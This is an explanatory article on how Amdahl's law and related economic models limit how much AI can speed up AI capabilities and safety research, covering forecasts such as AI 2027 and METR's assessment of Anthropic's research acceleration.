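# Amdahl's law and the limits of automating AI safety and capabilities research

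## What is Amdahl's law, and how does it apply to research?

Amdahl's law is a rule for working out how much faster a whole job becomes when only part of it speeds up. It goes back to a short paper by the IBM computer designer Gene Amdahl (1967) about machines with many processors. People now apply it to research that uses artificial intelligence (AI). AI systems can write code and analyze data much faster than researchers can, but they do far less to shorten a week-long training run or the wait for a colleague to read the results.

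Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes the coding and analysis ten times faster but doesn't speed up the other steps.

| Step | Days without AI | Days with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | 10 | 10 |
| Coding | 35 | 3.5 |
| Waiting for experiments | 25 | 25 |
| Analysis | 15 | 1.5 |
| Review and write-up | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 55 |

The project now takes 55 days, a speedup of 1.8. Better AI that made coding and analysis a hundred times faster would only shorten it to 50.5 days. Even if they took no time, the project would still take 50 days, so the speedup can never exceed 2.

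These figures are invented, but an even split is plausible. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, asked people what share of a researcher's time went to coding before AI. The median share they found reasonable was roughly 50%, though Kwa stresses that this number is very uncertain.

### The formula and its ceiling

Let the original project take one unit of time. The gated share, s, is the fraction of that time spent on steps that AI does not speed up. The other steps took 1 − s. If AI makes them k times faster, they now take (1 − s)/k, and the whole project takes s + (1 − s)/k. Dividing the old time by the new gives Amdahl's formula:

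speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

As k grows, the term (1 − s)/k shrinks toward zero and the speedup approaches its ceiling of 1/s. In the 100-day project, s is 0.5, so the ceiling is 2.

| Gated share (s) | Speedup at k = 2 | At k = 10 | At k = 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

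If AI only doubles the speed of the automated steps, the gated share makes a modest difference, with speedups ranging from 1.3 to 1.9. At k = 100, they range from 2 to almost 17. Two projects can therefore have similar speedups while AI is weak but very different ones as it improves.

Amdahl never wrote the formula down. The editors who reprinted the paper in 2007 remarked that it has no equations and a single figure. Amdahl defended the single fast processor against designs that linked many slower ones, because about 40% of the instructions that real programs executed were "data management housekeeping", which seemed to have to run in sequence. Amdahl thought a special-purpose machine might halve that share but was very unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. Housekeeping alone would then limit the speedup to between five and seven times, which corresponds to gated shares of 0.2 and about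 0.14. Amdahl concluded that effort spent on parallel processing would be wasted unless sequential processing improved by nearly as much. Amdahl also conceded that engineers had overcome one earlier bottleneck after another. A gated share describes how people work at a given time, and they can change it.

The overall speedup is even smaller when AI accelerates only a small step. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) applies Amdahl's law to hardware design. If AI makes a fifth of the work 20 times faster, the whole process becomes 1.235 times faster, and it can never become more than 1.25 times faster, however much AI speeds up that fifth. Wang notes that real workflows are not strictly serial, so the formula is an approximation.

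Very large speedups need a gated share close to zero. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a 2025 forum post, raises this objection to *AI 2027*, which forecasts that AI will make AI research 250 times and eventually 2,000 times faster. A 2,000-fold speedup allows a gated share of at most 0.05%, or 72 minutes of the 100-day project. In the comments, defenders of the forecast replied that its later milestones assume an AI better than people at nearly every part of the job, and the post's author agreed that the objection came mainly from misunderstanding those milestones. The reply works for steps that wait on people, but even an AI that is better than people at everything has to wait for a training run to finish.

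### What the gated share counts

The gated share is a share of the project's original time, not of its tasks. In the 100-day project, AI speeds up two of the five steps, which make up 40% of the steps but 50% of the days.

Counting lines of code can mislead much more. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and AI speeds up nothing else, the ceiling is 2 even when AI writes every line. Treating the remaining 20% of the code as the gated share would wrongly give a ceiling of 5.

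The ceiling on the total speedup depends on the gated share of the project's original time, before AI. With AI, the gated steps in the example fill 50 of 55 days, or 91%. Putting 0.91 into the formula gives a ceiling of 1.1, which is how much faster the project can still get from where it is now. A survey that asks researchers how they spend their time today can therefore be used to estimate the gains still to come, but it overstates the original gated share.

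Finally, the time in question is calendar time, including days when nobody works on the project. For example, according to *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025), academic peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers spent only about six hours on each round. An AI that cut the six hours to one would leave the 17 weeks almost unchanged, because most of that time is spent waiting in a queue.

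### Gustafson's reply

The best-known answer to Amdahl is *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988), from Sandia National Laboratories. It described three physics and engineering programs with serial shares of 0.4% to 0.8%, running on a machine with 1,024 processors. By Amdahl's formula, they should have run roughly 110 to 200 times faster than on one processor, but Gustafson's team got them to run 1,016 to 1,021 times faster.

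They did so by changing what they held fixed. People who get a faster computer rarely run the old problem on it. They use a finer grid or simulate more time steps, and they stop when the run takes about as long as they are willing to wait. The parallel part of the program grows with the problem, while loading the program and reading the data take about as long as before. Gustafson therefore fixed the run time and asked how long the enlarged problem would have taken on one processor. If s′ is the serial share of the time on the *parallel* machine and N is the number of processors, the answer, which Gustafson credits to a colleague, E. Barsis, is:

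scaled speedup = s′ + (1 − s′)N = N + (1 − N)s′

A research team can make the same choice. Suppose it keeps its 100 days, spends 50 of them on the gated steps as before, and spends the other 50 on coding and analysis at ten times the old speed. Without AI, that coding and analysis would have taken 500 days and the whole project 550, so the scaled speedup is 5.5. Amdahl's formula gives the same figure for this larger project, whose gated share is 50/550, or about 0.09, so the two men differ only in which project they time.

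The reply applies to research only to the extent that the gated steps stay the same size as a project grows. At Sandia, they roughly did. In research, more code gives reviewers more to read, and Anthropic found that human code review became a new bottleneck as the volume of code rose.

It also depends on what the extra work is worth. Anthropic describes more than 800 fixes that Claude made in April 2026, which cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. That is a real gain of the kind Gustafson described, but no existing project finished four years sooner, because nobody would have spent four years on the fixes. Other extra work is worth less. Kwa mentions colleagues at METR who now redo a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models human judgment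 as the serial part of AI-assisted work. In this model, AI lets people take on more *routine* problems in the same time, but someone still has to decide what the right answer to a new kind of problem would look like.

### Latency and throughput

Latency is the time it takes to finish one project, and throughput is the number of projects finished per month. AI can raise throughput a lot while barely reducing latency.

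Meta's work on recommendation models, the systems that choose what users see, is a clear example. In *Auto-RecSys*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) built AI agents that implement ideas for improving these models, launch the training runs, repair failures and analyze the results. A training run still takes days, but the hands-on work for each idea has fallen from hours or days to minutes. The attention that one idea used to require now covers more than a dozen, and several experiments finish each week because they run side by side.

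The 100-day project shows the same split. Suppose one researcher does all the work and fills every waiting day with another project. Each project takes 75 days of labor without AI and 30 with it, so throughput rises by a factor of 2.5, while latency improves by a factor of 1.8. Waiting for experiments doesn't limit throughput as long as there are enough computers to run everything at once, but framing, review and write-up still do because they take the researcher's time.

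Whether throughput or latency matters more depends on the purpose. A company looking for many small improvements cares mostly about throughput. Someone who needs to know whether a particular model is safe before its release date cares about latency, because finishing a dozen other studies that month wouldn't answer the question.

### Four kinds of bottleneck

Research slows down at human gates, where work waits for a person to decide, check or approve. In its interactive mode, the Meta system pauses at four of them: choosing the idea, reviewing the code, submitting the training run and reviewing the results. Users can switch the pauses off, but Li and colleagues warn that this risks using training time on weaker ideas. They prefer to do it only for low-risk ideas on models the system already has plenty of information about.

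Experiment latency is the time between starting an experiment and getting its result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the long wait to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved a model as one of the bottlenecks in AI development. Training a new generation of models can take months, according to *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research organization Forethought. It also says that more efficient algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, and that further gains could keep shortening them.

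Some insights also have to come in order, because each question depends on the answer to the last. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* illustrates this with a robot factory. No number of extra engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. The engineers would have to find improvements, build them and test them, probably over several rounds, with each round starting from the results of the one before.

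Parallel work also has diminishing returns. Doubling the number of researchers does not double progress, partly because two teams may do the same work without knowing it. In the formula, diminishing returns limit k, so a thousand copies of an AI researcher do not make the automated steps a thousand times faster. The other bottlenecks add to the gated share. These are human gates, experiment latency, and long chains of dependent insights when each link contains one of those waits.

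### Faster researchers or more researchers

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a 2026 essay prompted by a staff survey about one of Anthropic's models, defines two measures of how much AI helps an organization. Serial labor acceleration of X means that AI is as valuable to the organization as having every employee work X times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking, without AI. Parallel labor acceleration of X means that AI is as valuable as having X times as many employees of similar skill, working at normal speed.

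Redwood Research considers a parallel gain of X much less useful than a serial gain of the same size, and the 100-day project shows why. A researcher who works 2.5 times faster at everything does the 75 days of labor in 30 and still waits 25 days, so the project finishes on day 55. The AI in the example is ten times faster at coding and analysis only, but it leads to the same finish date, so it amounts to a serial labor acceleration of 2.5. Making the team 2.5 times as large would not finish the project by day 55. The new hires could share some of the coding, but they could not frame the question in four days instead of ten, and someone would have to coordinate them.

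Redwood Research distinguishes both measures from a third, current work acceleration, which is how much slower last week's work would have gone without AI. For the team that used its AI to enlarge the project, this is 5.5. The same AI can make coding 10 times faster, the current workload 5.5 times faster, labor as a whole 2.5 times faster and the original project 1.8 times faster. A claim that AI has made researchers "several times more productive" could refer to any of these.

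### Capabilities research and safety research

Capabilities research is work meant to make AI systems able to do more. For example, rewriting training code to run faster lets the same computers train a better model. Safety research is work meant to make AI systems behave as intended, or to find out whether they do. Its largest part is alignment research, which concerns the goals and values a system acts on. One alignment question is whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one.

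Some work is both safety and capabilities research. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind they prefer. This makes models better behaved and much easier to sell. People in the field have disagreed about whether RLHF was "really" safety research. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says it was, because later safety techniques build on it. Since some work belongs to both fields, any comparison between them describes typical projects, and the boundary is imprecise.

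Under Amdahl's law, if the gated share differs between safety and capabilities research, the same AI speeds them up unequally, even when both fields have full access to it and use it equally well. Safety research arguably has the larger gated share. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out that capabilities researchers can usually measure what they are after, so they can train a model, score it on a benchmark and adjust. Alignment researchers cannot safely give a powerful system the chance to do serious harm to see whether it would. They have to study stand-ins, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge what the results imply for the system they care about. People currently make most of the important judgments of this kind.

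This argument is based on the nature of the work, not on estimates of s for either field. Capabilities research is also gated, mainly by the long training runs that show whether an idea works at full scale, and this could offset part of the difference. But even a moderate gap would matter more as AI improves. If AI doubles the speed of the automated steps, a field with a gated share of 0.2 speeds up by a factor of 1.7, and a field with a gated share of 0.5 by a factor of 1.3. If AI makes those steps a hundred times faster, the factors are 4.8 and 2.0.

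## When can researchers work around a slow step?

Amdahl's law assumes that the work in a research project stays fixed. The 100-day project from the previous section needs ten days of framing and 15 of review and write-up, however fast coding becomes. But researchers can often change the plan. Someone who would once have spent four days deciding which of five designs to build can, with a fast coding agent, build all five and compare them. The new plan uses more code and less deliberation, and it can finish sooner than Amdahl's formula allows for the old one.

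How much sooner depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one kind of work makes up for less of another. If σ is 0, extra code doesn't help at all without extra review.

### A recipe that can change

Economists usually model such trades with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). Let f be the amount of fast work a team does, meaning the steps that AI speeds up, and let h be the amount of slow work. Both are relative to their levels before AI, and s is still the gated share of the original time. The team's research output, again relative to before, is:

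output = [(1 − s)f^ρ + s·h^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Suppose AI makes the fast work k times faster, and the team divides the same total hours between the two kinds of work in whatever way yields the most research. Its output then rises by this factor:

speedup = [s + (1 − s)k^(σ−1)]^(1/(σ−1))

At σ = 0, this is Amdahl's formula. As σ approaches 1, it approaches k^(1−s), the Cobb-Douglas case, in which the speedup has no ceiling because every tenfold rise in k multiplies it by the same factor. For any σ below 1, the term k^(σ−1) shrinks toward zero as k grows, which leaves a ceiling of s^(−1/(1−σ)). With a gated share s of 0.2, the ceiling is 5 at σ = 0 and 25 at σ = 0.5.

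| σ (with s = 0.2) | Speedup at k = 10 | At k = 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 4.2 | 7.3 | 8.5 |
| 0.5 | 4.9 | 12.8 | 25 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 6.3 | 39.8 | none |

Like the gated share, the elasticity matters much more once AI is very fast. The top and bottom rows differ by less than a factor of two at k = 10, but by a factor of eight at k = 100.

When σ is below 1, the team does best by moving some of its freed hours to the slow work. For example, with a gated share of 0.5 and k = 10, the team spent half its hours on the fast work before AI. Afterward it should spend 9% of its hours there if σ is 0, 24% if σ is 0.5, and still half if σ is 1.

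The team in Gustafson's reply keeps its hours evenly split, and its enlarged project counted as 5.5 times as much work. That figure doesn't measure the value of the extra work. Under Cobb-Douglas, the enlarged project is worth √10, or about 3.2, times as much research, because the tenth program adds less than the first.

### Waiting is different from working

This assumes that the slow steps consist of human work. Researchers who save an hour on coding can spend it on framing or review, but they can't use it to shorten an experiment that takes two weeks regardless of effort.

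In the 100-day project, the 50 gated days consist of 25 days of human work and 25 days of waiting. Suppose σ is 0.5 for everything people do. When AI makes coding and analysis ten times faster, the 75 days of labor shrink to about 22. The 25 days of waiting remain, so the project takes about 47 days, a modest improvement on the 55 days under Amdahl's formula. Even if σ were 1 and coding took no time, the project would still take 25 days, so the speedup could never exceed fourfold.

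When experiments are slow, researchers can still change which ones they run. In *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) imagine a company where AI makes coding about 100 times faster but does little to shorten experiments or the discussion of what to try next. They guess that research would go about five times faster, mostly because the company could use its computers better.

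Kokotajlo and Lifland think the largest gain, a factor of 1.5 to 3, would come from putting the company's best project first. Today, if a team that normally gets a fifth of the company's computers got all of them, it might go only 1.5 times faster, because the machines would have little useful to do while the team wrote code. With nearly instant coding, the next experiment could start soon after the last one ended, and the team could go about five times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate a further factor of 1.2 to 2 from running smaller experiments where possible, and another 1.2 to 2 from wasting less computing time, for example by catching bugs before a run and stopping it once the answer is clear. They add a factor of 1.1 to 1.5 for testing more variables at once, then reduce the total by up to a fifth because copies of one AI share blind spots. Multiplied together, these guesses give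 5.8, which they round down to 5.

These workarounds help a company that can choose among many experiments much more than a team that needs the result of one particular two-week run.

Inferring the gated share from such a forecast is also hard, because the answer depends on σ. With k at 100, a fivefold speedup fits a gated share of 0.19 if σ is 0, 0.39 if σ is 0.5 and 0.65 if σ is 1, so two people who agree about the overall speedup can still disagree widely about how much of research AI leaves untouched.

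### What eight times as much code implies

The best-known attempt to apply the CES model to real data is Kwa's July 2026 analysis of Anthropic. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa asked how much more research that implies, assuming coding took half of research time before AI and AI sped up nothing else.

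The Cobb-Douglas formula gives a speedup of 8^0.5, or about 2.8, which is a serial labor acceleration in the previous section's terms. AI progress as a whole speeds up by less because it also depends on computing power.

Nobody knows whether σ is 1 for AI research, so Kwa repeated the calculation for other values. The eightfold figure is the increase in the amount of code, which equals the coding speedup times the factor by which coding hours change. Each value of σ implies a different combination of speedup and change in hours.

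| σ | Coding speedup needed | Share of time now spent coding | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | impossible | – | – |
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The last column hardly changes because two effects nearly cancel, as METR's accompanying chart, *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output*, illustrates. If σ is low, researchers spend less of their time coding, so AI must have made each coding hour far more than eight times as productive, but the extra code is worth little. If σ is high, extra code is worth more, but part of the increase in code came from researchers spending more time coding, so AI's contribution was smaller.

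The cancellation is nearly perfect only because code output happened to grow eightfold. Kwa shows that, for σ close to 1, the estimate changes with σ in proportion to −ln M + (ln M)²/2, where M is the growth in code. This is zero when M is e², or about 7.4. If code output had grown twentyfold, the model would give 4.5 at σ = 1 but only 3.4 at σ = 0.5. The method will therefore become less dependable if code output keeps rising. It is still better than starting from the coding speedup. If we knew only that AI made coding eight times *faster*, the model would give anything from 1.8 at σ = 0 to 4.5 at σ = 2.

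#### Why strict complements don't fit

The first row of the table, σ = 0, is relevant to Amdahl's law. In this case, every unit of research needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of everything else. If coding became instantaneous, researchers who had spent half their time on other work could spend all their time on it and do twice as much. They would then need only twice as much code. With these fixed proportions, an eightfold rise in code would require coding to have taken up at least seven-eighths of research time before AI.

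Kwa goes further and argues that σ is at least 0.5. A lower value would require AI to make coding more than 23 times faster while Anthropic's staff spent less than 17% of their time on it, and Kwa finds both unlikely. Anthropic could check this by measuring the share of their time its researchers spend coding. If that share is about the same as before AI, σ is close to 1, and if it has fallen, σ is lower.

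#### Objections

Kwa's simplest model applies the same speedup to all code. AI probably helps less with high-stakes code, where mistakes are costly, so Kwa also tried a version in which that code gets only a third of the speedup on a logarithmic scale. For example, if AI makes work on routine code 27 times faster, it makes work on high-stakes code three times faster. This lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7.

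A more serious problem is that AI can be wordy, so eight times as many lines may not be eight times as much useful code. In an early-2025 METR experiment, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, which Kwa calls a sketchy central estimate, the real increase is 4.4-fold and the gain in research output falls to about twofold. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than that. By late 2025, when AI wrote most of the code, output per person was already 2.5 times the old level, and it has more than tripled since then without the models becoming much wordier.

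Researchers may also be producing code that barely matters. For example, Kwa's colleagues at METR have built a tool nobody would have written by hand, which draws the dependencies between a project's tasks. The CES model already allows for some of this, because extra code loses value quickly when σ is low. But every estimate in the table assumes that researchers divide their hours in the way that produces the most research. They might instead write code because it has become fun, or because their employer encourages it. People are poor judges of whether they are using their time well. In the same METR experiment, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Kwa attributes part of that slowdown to inexperience with AI, which wouldn't apply at Anthropic.

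Nate Rush, also at METR, thinks a twofold gain is plausible but that Kwa relies too heavily on a single metric. Rush points out that if the code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold. Cobb-Douglas then gives a gain of only 1.6. Kwa still thinks the true gain is probably above 2 and that 2.5 is a reasonable central estimate.

These objections also weaken the case against strict complements. If only a quarter of the new code is useful, useful output has only doubled, which is barely consistent with needing inputs in fixed proportions. The data rule out Amdahl's law only if enough of the extra code was useful.

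*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* directly estimates σ, here the elasticity between AI and human effort, at 0.25, which is lower than Kwa's minimum. The estimate is based on data from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. AI tools raised the number of code changes they made by 180%, but the number of projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%. With a gated share of 0.5, an elasticity of 0.25 would put the ceiling at 2.5, barely above Amdahl's 2.

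The two results concern different people and kinds of work, and releasing an app is not research. But the GitHub study tracks what happened to the code after people wrote it, while Kwa has to assume the work was useful. Until a company publishes comparable data on its researchers, a value well below 1 seems the safer guess for work that people still have to check and use.

### The argument over *AI 2027*

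Much of the public debate about Amdahl's law and AI research has focused on *AI 2027* because it forecasts such large speedups. For each of four milestones, it forecasts how much faster algorithms and other software would improve than if people worked without AI.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Forecast speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Any coding task in AI research, 30 times faster than the company's best coder | 5 |
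| Superhuman AI researcher | The whole job of the best AI researcher, 30 times faster | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best person | 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, vastly better than the best person | 2,000 |

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* objected that AI research involves many activities, including collecting data, designing evaluations and managing training runs, and that some will be hard to automate. The post's author gave an example in the comments. Suppose there are 200 such activities, each at least 0.1% of the work, and AI provides little help with ten of them. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so research can go at most 100 times faster, however good AI is at the other 190.

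The reply was that the later milestones rule this situation out by definition, because an AI that was hopeless at ten important activities wouldn't yet count as a superhuman AI researcher. A superhuman AI researcher also works 30 times faster than a person, so even the ten activities where it is no better than a person would take a thirtieth of the time. That raises the ceiling in the example from 100 to 3,000.

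The disagreement then moved to two other questions. One is how long it will take to reach an AI with no weak skills. If the milestone requires competence at everything, it is harder to reach than its name suggests, and Amdahl's law applies in full until then. If an AI is bad at choosing experiments, running thousands of fast copies doesn't help much, so people would still have to choose the experiments.

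The post quotes *AI 2027*'s answer for this intermediate period. If an AI is brilliant at choosing experiments but doesn't speed up implementing them, which takes half of researchers' time, Amdahl's law seems to cap the speedup at 2. But if the chosen experiments are much better, researchers learn more from each one, and progress can more than double. The post replied that research has too many parts for progress to be a simple product of two factors. In CES terms, the two sides disagree about σ. Multiplying the quality of experiments by their number resembles Cobb-Douglas, where a big enough gain in one factor can make up for any shortfall in the other. The post's model of research as a chain with a weakest link corresponds to σ = 0.

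As the example illustrates, AI can make a step better as well as faster, which Amdahl's formula leaves out. The example is less helpful for the near future, because AI has so far been better at implementing experiments than at choosing them. The same forecasters later expected smaller speedups before the full automation of coding. In significant part for this reason, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put that milestone about three to five years later than their earlier model had.

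The other open question is computing power. One defender of the forecast agreed that it could be a very important bottleneck, and argued that the objection should have been about that instead of automation. The forecast does account for it. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that if every researcher worked 30 times faster with the same computers, progress would be only about seven times faster, because each hour of thought would have a thirtieth of the computing power. Their estimate of a 25-fold speedup from a superhuman AI researcher also counts the benefit of many more workers, all as good as the best person. That estimate draws on informal surveys, one of which had six respondents. When they instead multiplied their guesses for each workaround, they got 417 and rejected it as too high. They used the same method to get the fivefold figure for the superhuman coder, which is a reason to be wary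 of that figure too.

To reach the highest multipliers, AI would have to get far more out of each experiment. The defender thought that better judgment and flawless implementation could make a fixed amount of computing power more than 100 times as useful. They argued that the best employees at an AI company are probably ten times better at using computing power than the median employee, and that nothing suggests people are near the limit. This extrapolates well beyond what anyone has observed.

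### Can automation outpace the hard tasks?

The analysis so far has held the gated share fixed as AI gets faster. In practice, AI also learns to do new tasks, which shrinks the share and raises the ceiling. Halving the gated share doubles the ceiling if σ is 0 and quadruples it if σ is 0.5. Research might therefore keep accelerating even though hard-to-automate tasks slow it at every moment.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) worked out when this would happen. The paper models AI research as a large set of tasks that complement one another, with σ below 1. AI can do some of them, and only people can do the rest. Even with unlimited AI labor, research would hit the same ceiling as before, with the human-only share of tasks in place of s. Tadepalli asks whether AI progress could still keep accelerating without more computers or researchers, which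 the paper calls a software intelligence explosion.

The share of research that only humans can do must shrink quickly enough to keep raising the ceiling on the overall speedup. At the same time, AI must become efficient enough that the same computers supply ever more labor. People remain the bottleneck if AI only becomes more efficient, while new skills without that efficiency spread a fixed amount of computing power over more and more tasks.

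No public list of AI research tasks shows which ones AI can do, so Tadepalli estimates indirectly how fast the share of work that only people can do is shrinking. The estimate uses METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI completes half the time, based on how long they take skilled people. METR found that this length had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than this and none longer, and uses the time people took on 96 of METR's test tasks to calculate that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. Slightly less than half of the trend comes from better software, and only that part counts when computing power is fixed.

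On these figures, hard-to-automate tasks are not the main obstacle. Every time cumulative research effort doubles, the human-only share falls by a factor of about 2.5 and the ceiling rises about elevenfold, while a twofold rise would be enough to keep progress from slowing. When Tadepalli varied all the inputs over their plausible ranges, the human-only share shrank fast enough in 85% of simulations, but AI became cheaper fast enough in only 56%. Both conditions held in 49%. Tadepalli stresses that the 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion.

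The elevenfold figure uses σ = 0.61, which Tadepalli borrowed from an Epoch AI model of automation because no estimate exists for AI research tasks. Setting σ to 0, which is Amdahl's law in its strictest form, wouldn't prevent an explosion in this model, provided the human-only share keeps shrinking at the recent rate. With the other inputs unchanged, the ceiling would still rise about 2.5-fold with each doubling of effort, which is more than enough.

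That proviso is the weak point. The model ranks tasks by length alone, so a judgment that takes an expert ten minutes, such as whether an odd result is a bug or a discovery, counts as automated once AI can handle ten-minute tasks. METR's test tasks are also mostly crisp, meaning they have clear criteria for success, but research includes many fuzzy tasks, where experts may disagree about whether the result is good. If even short fuzzy tasks stay hard for AI, the human-only share could level off well above zero, and the ceiling would then stop rising. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need.

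Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) reach a similar but more guarded conclusion in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They think an intelligence explosion could happen even if some tasks are hard to automate, as long as AI takes over the others fast enough. Their evidence, which they call indirect, comes from a theoretical model of automated research in both software and hardware. They found no data on which tasks are likely to stay difficult or how much those tasks would slow everything else.

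Chan and colleagues treat slow processes as a separate problem that faster automation does not solve in the same way. Training runs can take three months or more. Developers could avoid some of this wait by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or by finding methods that reach the same ability with less training. They say it is unclear how far either approach can go. They want governments to consider requiring AI companies to report how much training runs, experiments and hard-to-automate tasks slow their progress, since only the companies have much of the relevant data.

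## How much has AI sped up capabilities research so far?

In 2026, Anthropic showed outsiders some of the data that Chan and colleagues want companies to report. A small team from METR studied the company for eleven weeks. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is the best public evidence on how much AI has sped up capabilities research. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. Readers can't fully check either conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

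### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). From August 12 to October 29, the team held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not request or receive access to those models, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

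The central measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests two possible reasons: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 is an overestimate, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

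Anthropic also progressed rather slowly before late 2025, which makes any later pace look good by comparison. But the unreleased models make a lasting change more plausible. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single jump when Claude Mythos Preview appeared, with the usual pace before and after it, could explain the results if we only had the public models, but this doesn't explain the newer internal models.

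METR based its overall judgment on more than the index. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The judgment applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR is unsure how well it applies to broader, less defined work, such as deciding which research question to pursue.

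A factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which a company meets when its models improve at twice the fastest pace they sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In *AI is dramatically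 accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets METR's later findings as showing that Anthropic has crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

#### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR guesses about 80%, with substantial uncertainty. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks factors other than AI probably mattered a lot in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) adds that METR had no decisive evidence on AI's role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. One employee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they try far more ideas with AI.

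So far, AI has mostly helped people do research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

METR's reasons for the 80% figure and its estimates of algorithmic progress are among the redactions. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

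*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports the finding most relevant to Amdahl's law, which is that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration in the coming year. If one slow step already limited the pace of Anthropic's capabilities research, METR should have had a good chance of noticing it. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too, so readers can't check the finding.

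There is no matching estimate for safety research. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the work before METR reached a conclusion.

### What Anthropic's staff report

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains in their own work. In March 2026, the company polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower but found the claim plausible. By October, staff voting with emoji in informal Slack polls said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster.

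METR treated the Slack polls as very loose evidence. In its earlier review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) criticized a staff survey for its overly small sample, poor framing and overly coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low, but thought the survey provided little support for it.

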